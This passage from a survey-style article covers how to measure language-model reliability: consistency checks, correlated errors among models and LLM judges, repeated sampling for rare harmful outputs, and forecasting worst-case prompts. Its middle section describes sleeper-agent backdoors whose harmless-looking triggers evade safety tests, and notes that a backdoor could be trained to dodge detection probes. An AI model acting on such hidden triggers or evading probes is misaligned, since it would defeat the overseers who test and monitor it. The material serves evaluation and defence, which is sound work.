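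That test requires someone to know the formula. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr propose tests for questions whose answers nobody knows. They ask a model several related questions and check whether its answers obey a rule that must hold whatever the correct answers are. If the answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

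Researchers tested models for consistency in chess, forecasting and legal decisions. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of boards that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would improve and then worsen, which is impossible. A model acting as a judge granted bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a felony to his or her criminal record.

Such a rule can also put a lower limit on the size of the error. Suppose a model gives a probability a for an event and b for the event not happening. Whatever the true probability p is,

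|a − p| + |b − (1 − p)| ≥ |a + b − 1|

Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that an event will happen and, when asked separately, a 45% probability that it won't. The two answers should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%. Their errors therefore total at least 15 percentage points, so at least one answer is off by 7.5 points or more.

A user can check the historian's year of birth in a similar way. After getting "1912" ten times, the user can ask how old the historian was at the end of 1940. An answer of "36" implies a birth year of 1904, which contradicts the earlier answer. An answer of "28" is consistent with 1912, but this shows only that the two answers are either both right or both wrong.

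### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), which Google DeepMind published on November 24, 2026, tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions. One question shows a photograph of a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

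The researchers included an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had gotten it wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores are not typical of easy questions in general. At least three of four people answered each original question correctly, according to Faisal, but their average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%, so the questions were not trivial for people either.

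The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. To pass a family of four questions, a model had to answer each question correctly four times out of four, for 16 correct answers in total. The same five models passed between 80.5% and 92.4% of families, with an average of 85.8%. The weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%.

These scores combine the effect of repeating a question with the effect of varying it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right on 97.8% of single tries and passed 92.4% of families. If its errors had fallen at random across all answers, it would have passed only about 70% of families (0.978 to the 16th power), so the errors must cluster. At least two patterns would fit:

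| Assumed pattern of errors | Single tries right | Questions right in all four tries | Families passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each question is always right or always wrong, independently of its variants | 97.8% | 97.8% | 91.5% |
| All errors fall in 7.6% of families, where each answer has a 29% chance of being wrong | 97.8% | 94.3% | 92.4% |

In the first pattern, the errors would appear only when the question is varied, not when it is repeated. In the second, repeats account for 3.5 points of the loss and variants for 1.9. The third column separates the two effects because its score depends on whether a model answers one question correctly every time, regardless of its answers to the rest of the family. If a benchmark reports this score beside the other two, readers can see which kind of error a model makes.

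Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, adds that 316 of the 544 questions include an image, and that 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging positions, directions or paths and 23% from miscounting objects. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text; a model that misreads an image can reason correctly and still get the wrong answer.

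### Misconceptions

A model that has learned a falsehood will usually repeat it however the question is worded. If the training data had consistently given the historian's birth year as 1912, all ten wordings would produce 1912 and the entropy would be 0. Asking related questions might not reveal the error either, because the model can calculate an age that matches the wrong year. The invented package names that Churilov found under many different prompts are a real example of errors that persist when the prompt changes.

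Agreement across paraphrases is better evidence that an answer is correct than agreement across repeats, because it rules out errors that depend on one phrasing. But to find a misconception, someone has to compare the answer with a source outside the model.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a behavior that someone trains into a model so that it appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The per-prompt error rate may be close to 1 with the trigger and close to 0 without it, so a tester who asks ordinary questions sees a normal model, even after repeating or paraphrasing them many times.

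Hubinger and colleagues built models of this kind in 2024 and named them sleeper agents. According to *SilentCall* (2026), cues such as the year stated in the prompt made the models produce harmful text, and the behavior persisted through safety training. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that such a trigger can look entirely harmless, which helps these models pass standard safety tests. If every test prompt carries the same date, and that date is not the trigger, rewording the questions will not introduce the trigger.

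A tester who suspects that the date triggers a backdoor can try different dates, but a secret phrase is much harder to guess. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ five-token sequences, so researchers look for traces that the backdoor leaves in the model.

One approach is to reconstruct the trigger, the wording that sets off the error. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that flagged 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 25% (the upper end of the 95% interval). The scanner did less well when the harmful output varied. In tests on six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, it found a working trigger in most but not all. The largest models tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer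 than the leading commercial models probably have.

A search can be useful even if it never finds the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that produces groups of prompts close to the trigger. For an open copy of a sleeper agent whose trigger was a deployment marker, the top group consisted of phrases about being deployed. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, so a tester who watched only the model's answers would have seen nothing wrong, but an investigator could use the phrases to narrow the search to triggers related to deployment.

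Another approach is to monitor the model's hidden states during use, which doesn't require finding the trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. Some were trained only on general examples that did not contain the trigger. These results come from models that researchers had built for the purpose. An attacker who knew about a probe could train the backdoor to avoid it, and the same signal may not appear in other model families. As with other probes, customers of a commercial service would have to rely on the provider to run them.

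## Errors that different models share

If a model wrongly answers "1912" ten times out of ten, asking it again won't correct the error, but another model may answer "1904". A second model helps less when the two often fail on the same questions, especially if they give the same wrong answer.

### What correlation does to a second check

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If the misses have a correlation of r, then

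P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

where p is the share that each checker misses on its own.

| Correlation r | Errors that both miss | Chance that the second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At r = 0.5, the second checker still catches nearly half of the errors the first one missed. But 5.5% of errors get past both checkers, compared with the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

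With three or more checkers, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them miss the same error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof of this. For example, if three checkers each miss 10% of errors and every pair jointly misses 5.5%, the share that all three miss can be anywhere from 1% to 5.5%.

When two models write out their answers, a user can notice an error even if both are wrong. If one answers "1912" and the other "1915", the user knows that at least one is wrong. Comparing the answers misses the error only if both models give the same wrong answer. If both models are wrong on 5.5% of questions and their answers match on 60% of those, they give the same wrong answer on 3.3% of all questions.

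### How often wrong answers match

The 60% figure comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), who studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the recorded answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

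| Leaderboard | Wrong answers that match | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

The HELM questions have three wrong options each, so two models choosing wrong options at random would match a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, so chance matches are less common. The 60% agreement on HELM is 1.8 times the chance rate, while the 42% on Hugging Face is 3.3 times. As a share of the largest possible excess over chance, the two are close, at 40% for HELM and 34% for Hugging Face.

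Random choice is also a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two models with nothing in common might both choose the one that a careless student would pick. The matches therefore don't prove that shared training caused the errors, though a user who relies on the second model is misled in either case.

Kim and colleagues then examined what makes two models choose the same wrong answer. On HELM, their regression implies that two models of average accuracy from different developers do so on about 60% of the questions both get wrong, and on about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Having the same developer added only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 7 points, a shared base architecture added 8, and higher accuracy in both models added 5. Some matches had no obvious explanation. For example,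 Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, but the two chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 job descriptions, and their differences from human ratings were again correlated. The researchers simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% would have gotten no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, which would also make the models agree.

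### Similarity beyond accuracy and chance

Counting matches among wrong answers ignores the questions that only one model gets wrong. Raw agreement over all questions is also flawed, because accurate models agree mostly by both being right. For example, two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

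κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the observed agreement. For each question, it is the chance that one answer drawn from each model would match, Σ p₁(o)·p₂(o) over the options o, and CAPA averages this over all questions. E is the agreement expected from independent models that are equally accurate:

E = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)·m

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option, and m is the average of 1/(k − 1) for questions with k options. The first term covers agreement on right answers, and the second covers accidental agreement on wrong ones. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and the maximum is 1.

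If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, E is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. If they also agree on 80% of the questions, κ is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Question difficulty explained little of it, and the researchers don't claim to know the cause.

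### Models as judges

Developers often use one model, the judge, to grade another's answers. When Kim and colleagues used a judge's own answers as the answer key, a wrong answer passed whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own developer. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

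Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade written answers from 39 models without reference answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Much of that reflects accuracy, since accurate models resemble accurate judges partly because they know the same things. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Excluding models from the judge's own developer wouldn't remove the bias, because the judge also favors similar models from other developers.

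### Tests on newer models

The pattern holds for models from 2026. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If one of them erred, another therefore erred on the same pair about 60% of the time. To express this as a number of independent judges, the paper uses

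n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

which gives 1.4 for these three. Judges from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with each other.

Part of that 0.56 may come from mistakes in the benchmark. If 4% of the reference labels were wrong and each judge were right 96% of the time, independently of the others, the judges would appear to be about 92% accurate. Their measured errors would have a correlation of 0.46, because correct answers would be marked wrong wherever the label was wrong. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, which barely changed the correlation, but they used ten weaker judges with an average accuracy of about 63%. Those judges make so many errors of their own that a few bad labels have little effect.

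Mistakes in the answer key could also explain other cases in which models agree on a wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, including one on which all 37 chose the same wrong option. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions. Each Claude model missed 12 to 15 of the same questions as GPT-4.1 and chose the same wrong option on 50% to 71% of them, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. On one question, all four models chose D, while the answer key listed B.

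*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used labels that are harder to dispute, each the majority view of 100 people. Nine models from seven families did tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On three sets of 1,000 questions, the nine were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges. In one set, all nine were wrong on 51 questions, though fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost certainly be right.

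### Why another study found little overlap

Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one model's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors of a second model. This doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' 60%, because the two percentages have different denominators. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues also included questions that the second model answered correctly.

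Suppose the first model repeats an error on 1,000 questions. The second model gets 320 of them wrong and gives the same wrong answer as the first on 60% of those, or 192. It repeats that answer in every sample on half of the 192, so the two models share a repeated error on 96 of the 1,000 questions, or 9.6%. These numbers are invented, but they show that both findings can be true of the same two models.

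The tasks also differ. Tan and colleagues' models wrote their own answers, which can be wrong in many ways, while a multiple-choice question gives every model the same few tempting options. Both numbers matter when choosing a second model. The low one suggests that the second model will often disagree with an error the first model repeats, and the high one suggests that its agreement is weak evidence when the question is hard.

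### Whether a panel is worth its cost

A second model is most useful for errors that resampling the first model can't expose. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five similar-sized models. The mixed set better separated right answers from wrong ones. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, the other models disagreed significantly more with the wrong answers than with the right ones.

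A second model can also check a finished solution. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit as the percentage of accepted solutions that are right minus the percentage of all solutions that are right. Suppose 60% of solutions are right, and the checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 82% of accepted solutions are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the checker shares the solver's mistakes and accepts 80% of the wrong solutions, the gain is only 3 points. Across 37 models, gains were largest when the checker came from another family and smallest when a model checked itself. Stronger models were better at checking other families' work. This is compatible with the rise in similarity, because a stronger checker makes fewer errors, even though a larger fraction of them may be shared with other models.

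Majority voting among programs can prevent many failures, but not those that most of the programs share. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which people had independently written the same missile-defense program. AI agents wrote 48 versions, which the researchers ran on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if versions failed independently. Majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a trio. About 68% of the possible trios never failed. The rest, in which two versions had the same fault, failed on an average of 416 inputs, more than the average single version. Many of the shared faults came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

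In Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues' *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and the figure fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

The main argument against panels is that one good model often does as well. Kohli's panel of nine judges scored 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% on the three tasks, and the best single judge scored 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the votes didn't show which one.

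However, finding the best model requires labeled questions, and the best judge differed between the first two of Kohli's tasks. Without labels, a user who picked one of the nine models at random for the first task would have scored 67.5% on average, 4.5 points lower than the panel.

Adding weaker models makes a panel more independent, but not always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, below the 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a set of safety judgments, where the leading models had little advantage, the mixed panel was more accurate, by 71.3% to 68.0%.

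The returns from adding models also diminish quickly. Kohli's first five judges supplied 90% of the independence that all nine did. A second model therefore looks worth paying for, but a ninth doesn't, at least for a plain vote. The second model may be more useful for flagging possible errors than for voting. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes using a stronger, more expensive model only when two models disagree. This saves money by skipping cases where they agree, so it doesn't catch the errors they share.

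It is hard to choose in advance two models that will rarely fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tried to predict shared failure in 703 pairs of models from differences in the text they produce. The best measure had a correlation of only −0.148 with shared failure. Testing candidate pairs on questions with known answers is more dependable.

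### Checks that don't share the models' training

Running a program catches errors that several models would miss, provided the tests trigger them, because the result doesn't depend on a model's understanding of the code. Ron and colleagues accepted only programs that passed 200 random tests, but a program that fails on 387 inputs in a million passes 200 such tests about 93% of the time. The tests must also check for the right behavior. If a model writes both the program and the tests, both can contain the same misreading of the task.

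Retrieval means looking up a source and comparing the answer with it. A birth register can settle the historian's year of birth even when ten models agree on 1912. In the SelfCheckGPT experiment, a real encyclopedia paragraph helped more than 20 further samples did. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends grounding (basing answers on source texts) over consensus among models. Retrieval fails if the source is wrong, particularly if the models learned the error from it.

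In a formal proof, a small program checks that every step follows from fixed rules, so it doesn't matter how many models found the argument persuasive. The remaining risk is in the statement being proved. Someone who wants a correct sorting program might ask for a proof that its output is always in ascending order, but a program that always returns an empty list also satisfies that statement.

Human experts have different training, but they share errors too. Kohli estimates that the human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, using the same formula that gave 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The comparison is biased in favor of people because the annotators' majority vote also defined the right answer, so any mistake that most of them shared would count as correct.

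### Correlated evidence in alignment research

Combining correlated evidence becomes a larger problem if AI systems take over alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI system is trying to deceive them. An overall safety assessment has to combine many results whose uncertainties are correlated. Agents that share weights, training and data add correlations that human research wouldn't have, and the volume of their output makes those correlations harder to spot.

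Suppose ten studies all conclude that a new system is safe, and each would wrongly clear a dangerous system 10% of the time. If the studies are independent, all ten would clear a dangerous system once in ten billion cases. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would clear any system. The chance that all ten clear a dangerous system is then about 5%, and a hundred more studies with the same assumption wouldn't lower it. Someone who first thought the system had a 20% chance of being dangerous should now put that chance at about 1.2%, assuming that the studies always clear a safe system. If they treated the studies as independent, they would put it at almost zero.

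The 5% matters most in this calculation, and a reviewer can't get it from the ten studies. The reviewer would have to judge how likely the studies are to share a flaw nobody has noticed. If the reviewer is another copy of the same model, it may share the flaw as well.

Human research has the same weakness, though some alignment work avoids much of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one known failure at a time, such as deception or flattery, and their success was measured on benchmarks chosen in advance rather than left to open-ended judgment. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* contends that nobody can directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced system. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and then judge how well the results reflect the system's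 behavior when the stakes are real.

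## Testing for rare harmful outputs by repeated sampling

Safety tests often run each prompt once and report the share of harmful answers. Two very different patterns of failure can produce the same share.

Suppose a tester has two sets of 1,000 prompts. In set A, every prompt gets a harmful answer 1% of the time. In set B, ten prompts always get a harmful answer and the other 990 never do. With one sample per prompt, the tester should expect about ten harmful answers from either set. After 100 samples per prompt, about 63% of the prompts in set A will have produced at least one harmful answer, compared with 1% in set B.

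A developer can repair set B by finding the ten failing prompts, working out what they have in common and retraining the model on similar ones. In set A, no particular prompts cause the failures, so the developer has to lower the error rate on all prompts at once or check every answer before the user sees it. A filter that reads only the prompts could stop the failures in set B, but it couldn't predict which prompts in set A will fail. Limiting how often a user can retry helps only with set A, because the failing prompts in set B produce a harmful output on the first try.

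The tester can tell the two sets apart by rerunning each of the ten or so failed prompts 20 times, which takes only about 200 extra samples. In set B, every rerun fails, while in set A, about 82% of the rerun prompts don't fail again (0.99 to the 20th power). Real models usually show a mixture of the two patterns.

### What a clean test rules out

If a prompt has an error rate of p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n samples is

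1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, this gives the 63% for set A.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate when a test finds no harmful outputs. If the error rate is p, the probability that all n samples are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p is larger than about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So n clean samples show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most about 3/n. After 300 clean samples, the rate could still be 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at most one in a million, a tester would need about three million clean samples.

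The limit applies only to what the tester sampled. If all 300 samples came from one prompt, it applies only to that prompt's error rate. If they came from 300 prompts picked at random from those that users send, the 1% limit applies to the average error rate across all the prompts users send, so one prompt in a hundred could still fail every time.

### Refusals that change between samples

A model may refuse a harmful request in one sample and comply in the next. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, running each request five times at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Averaged over the four models, the label varied across the five runs for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

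Many of these changes are less alarming than they sound. The label changed at least once across the 20 answers for 24.9% of requests, but for only 11.4% if partial help counts as a refusal. Requests for copyrighted text had by far the least stable labels, and it is often unclear whether answering them does harm. The grader also caused some of the changes. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, but the grader labeled nine of those sets inconsistently.

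Larsen recommends one sample per request at temperature zero and at least three at higher temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single sample matched the majority label across five samples for 98.7% of requests at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. But the majority label is a poor target for finding rare harm, because a request that the model refuses three times and fully helps with twice is still labeled "refusal".

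Lowering the temperature makes test results vary less between runs because it pushes each prompt's error rate towards 0 or 1, as in the earlier example of three openings. The model's errors then look more like those in set B.

In an experiment with 100 harmful prompts, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) found that the average success rate of a single try was mostly flat across temperatures, except at the highest ones. But the success rates of individual prompts took a much wider variety of values as the temperature rose, as one would expect if low temperatures had kept them near 0 or 1.

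A test at temperature zero will thus give nearly the same result each time, but the model still has its reproducible failures, and a product that runs at temperature 1 will also have the random ones that the test suppressed. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, drew 100 samples per prompt from a small Gemma model. It failed in 5.5% of samples at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Most of the risk was still there at temperature zero. (Broadwater takes the 5.5% as a sign of randomness, but prompts that fail in all 100 samples would produce it too.)

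Broadwater also tested four models on about 225 prompts, first with three samples per prompt and then with 20 to 100. Some models that looked alike in the smaller test differed by up to a factor of two in the larger one. Most estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 samples.

Every sample from a prompt has the same chance of failing, so the paper's conclusion that small tests underestimate the failure rate can't be true of the average rate. More samples make the average more precise, and they raise the share of prompts that have failed *at least once*. A rate for one try therefore measures something different from a rate for a hundred tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* makes a related point about attacks, that anyone can raise a success rate by sampling repeatedly and counting a prompt as broken if any try works.

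### Harmful answers that take thousands of samples

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled many more answers per request. They drew 10,000 answers at temperature 1 to each of 313 harmful requests, without adding any trick to get around the model's safety training. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

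| Model | One answer at temperature zero | 10,000 answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models' ranking depends on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at low sample counts, but to more requests beyond about 1,000 samples per request.

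With this many samples per prompt, grader errors become a serious problem. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, then after 10,000 samples each, about 63% of prompts that produced only safe answers will appear to have failed. Even if every flagged Olmo answer in the table were a false alarm, the grader would have wrongly flagged only about 2 in 100,000 answers. If it is equally accurate on the other models, false alarms can't explain the 74.0% for Llama.

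### How graders inflate success

Graders disagree widely about the results of this kind of experiment. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama 2-7B 50 harmful requests 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8, again with no jailbreak technique added. The table shows the share of requests with at least one success, according to each grader.

| Grader | Requests with a success in 100 answers |
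|---|---|
| Looks for stock refusal phrases and counts their absence as success | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B, following written criteria | 50% |
| Informal reading by hand | About 42% |

With one answer per request, all three automatic graders had reported 0%. The phrase-matching grader counted incoherent text as a successful attack if it contained no refusal. For one family of attacks, tested on three models, phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0% and Qwen3-30B gave 2.7%.

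The 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ formula applies to false alarms as well as to real failures. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a perfectly safe model will look like set A, with 63% of its prompts "broken" after 100 tries. Rerunning the flagged prompts won't expose the mistake, because false alarms appear on some runs and not others, just as real stochastic errors do. The tester can find them by reading the flagged answers, which are usually few, and should also read some of the answers the grader passed to check for harmful ones it missed.

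Even by the strictest count, a model that had refused every request on a single try gave harmful answers to about four in ten when sampled repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training may suppress harmful answers without ruling them out. They recommend plotting the share of requests that get a harmful answer against the number of tries.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

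Drawing 10,000 samples for every prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling, an established method for estimating the probability of rare events. They made a less safe variant of each model, in which harmful answers are common, and drew samples from the variant. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

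p̂ = (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of samples, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that answer under the original model, and Q(xᵢ) is its probability under the variant.

Suppose one harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 2 under the variant. Of 1,000 samples from the variant, about 500 will be that answer, and each counts as 0.0002. Dividing their total of 0.1 by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 0.0001. A thousand samples from the original model would miss the answer 90% of the time.

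Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples.

The method works only if the variant fails in the same ways as the original. If the variant almost never writes the original model's harmful answers, a sample of ordinary size will contain none of them, and the estimate will be too low. The method also requires access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models. The tests covered single questions and models without a reasoning mode.

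Even a precise estimate for one prompt may not hold for another wording. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The rates of harmful output often changed by several powers of ten. In one case, Phi-4's estimated rate was below one in a million for the original request and 19% for the rewording with the highest rate.

They then used the estimated rates for 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest rate among the remaining 70%. If F(τ) is the share of tested prompts with a rate no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers appear to have split the requests at random, in which case nearly every "new" request was a rewording of one they had already tested.

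Importance sampling also works on prompts. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* reports experiments at temperature zero, where each input either always or never produces a given token, as in set B. The task was to estimate what share of random inputs produce the token, for shares between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The computing budget allowed only about 65,000 tries. Sampling from inputs that were likely to produce the token, then reweighting, gave the best estimates.

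A rival method, which fits a distribution to the model's internal numbers and extrapolates into its tail, did less well but still beat plain sampling. ARC finds it more promising in the long run because it doesn't require finding an input that fails, which sometimes nobody can do, for example when a secret phrase triggers the failure. The models tested had only one to four layers and the behavior was a single token, so the tests were much simpler than estimating how often a real model gives harmful answers.

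### Forecasting the worst prompt in a larger deployment

A test may cover a thousand prompts, while a popular service receives billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to extrapolate from the worst prompts in a small test to the worst in a much larger deployment.

They start from the elicitation probability of each query, which is the chance that a sampled answer shows a particular behavior. This is the per-prompt error rate for that behavior. From it they define three measures of risk for n queries:

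- the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among them,
- the behavior frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ, and
- the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one harmful answer if each query gets one sample, or 1 − Πᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1% | 100% |
| Behavior frequency, with a threshold of 50% | 0% | 1% |
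| Aggregate risk over the 1,000 prompts | 99.996% | 100% |

The aggregate risk is almost the same for both sets, so it can't guide a repair. The other two measures separate the sets clearly.

To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. It is about −2.6 for one in a million, −1.5 for 1% and 0.4 for 50%.

They then look at S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ. Statistical theory shows that the highest values in large samples tend to follow one of three standard patterns, whatever distribution the values come from, as long as it meets fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the pattern known as the Gumbel distribution, for which

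S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β))

where μ and β set its position and width. When ψ is large, the inner exponential is small, and 1 − exp(−ε) is close to ε for small ε. The share is then approximately e^(−(ψ − μ)/β), and its logarithm is a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a = −1/β and b = μ/β

In a test of m queries, the highest score has a share of about 1/m at or above it, the next highest 2/m, and so on. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores by ordinary least squares, then extend it. The worst of n queries should be near the score Q that only one query in n exceeds. Setting S(Q) to 1/n gives

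−ln n = aQ + b

Q = −(ln n + b)/a

and converting back gives the forecast probability, p = exp(−e^(−Q)). (The paper prints ln n − b in the formula for Q, which has the wrong sign.)

In an invented example, a test of 1,000 queries gives a line with a = −4.605 and b = −16.12.

| Share of queries at or above this score | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.5 | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
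| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |

The worst query in the test gives a harmful answer about six times in 10,000, so sampling each query once would almost certainly miss it. The worst of 100,000 queries should give one about once in 15 tries.

### How good the forecasts were

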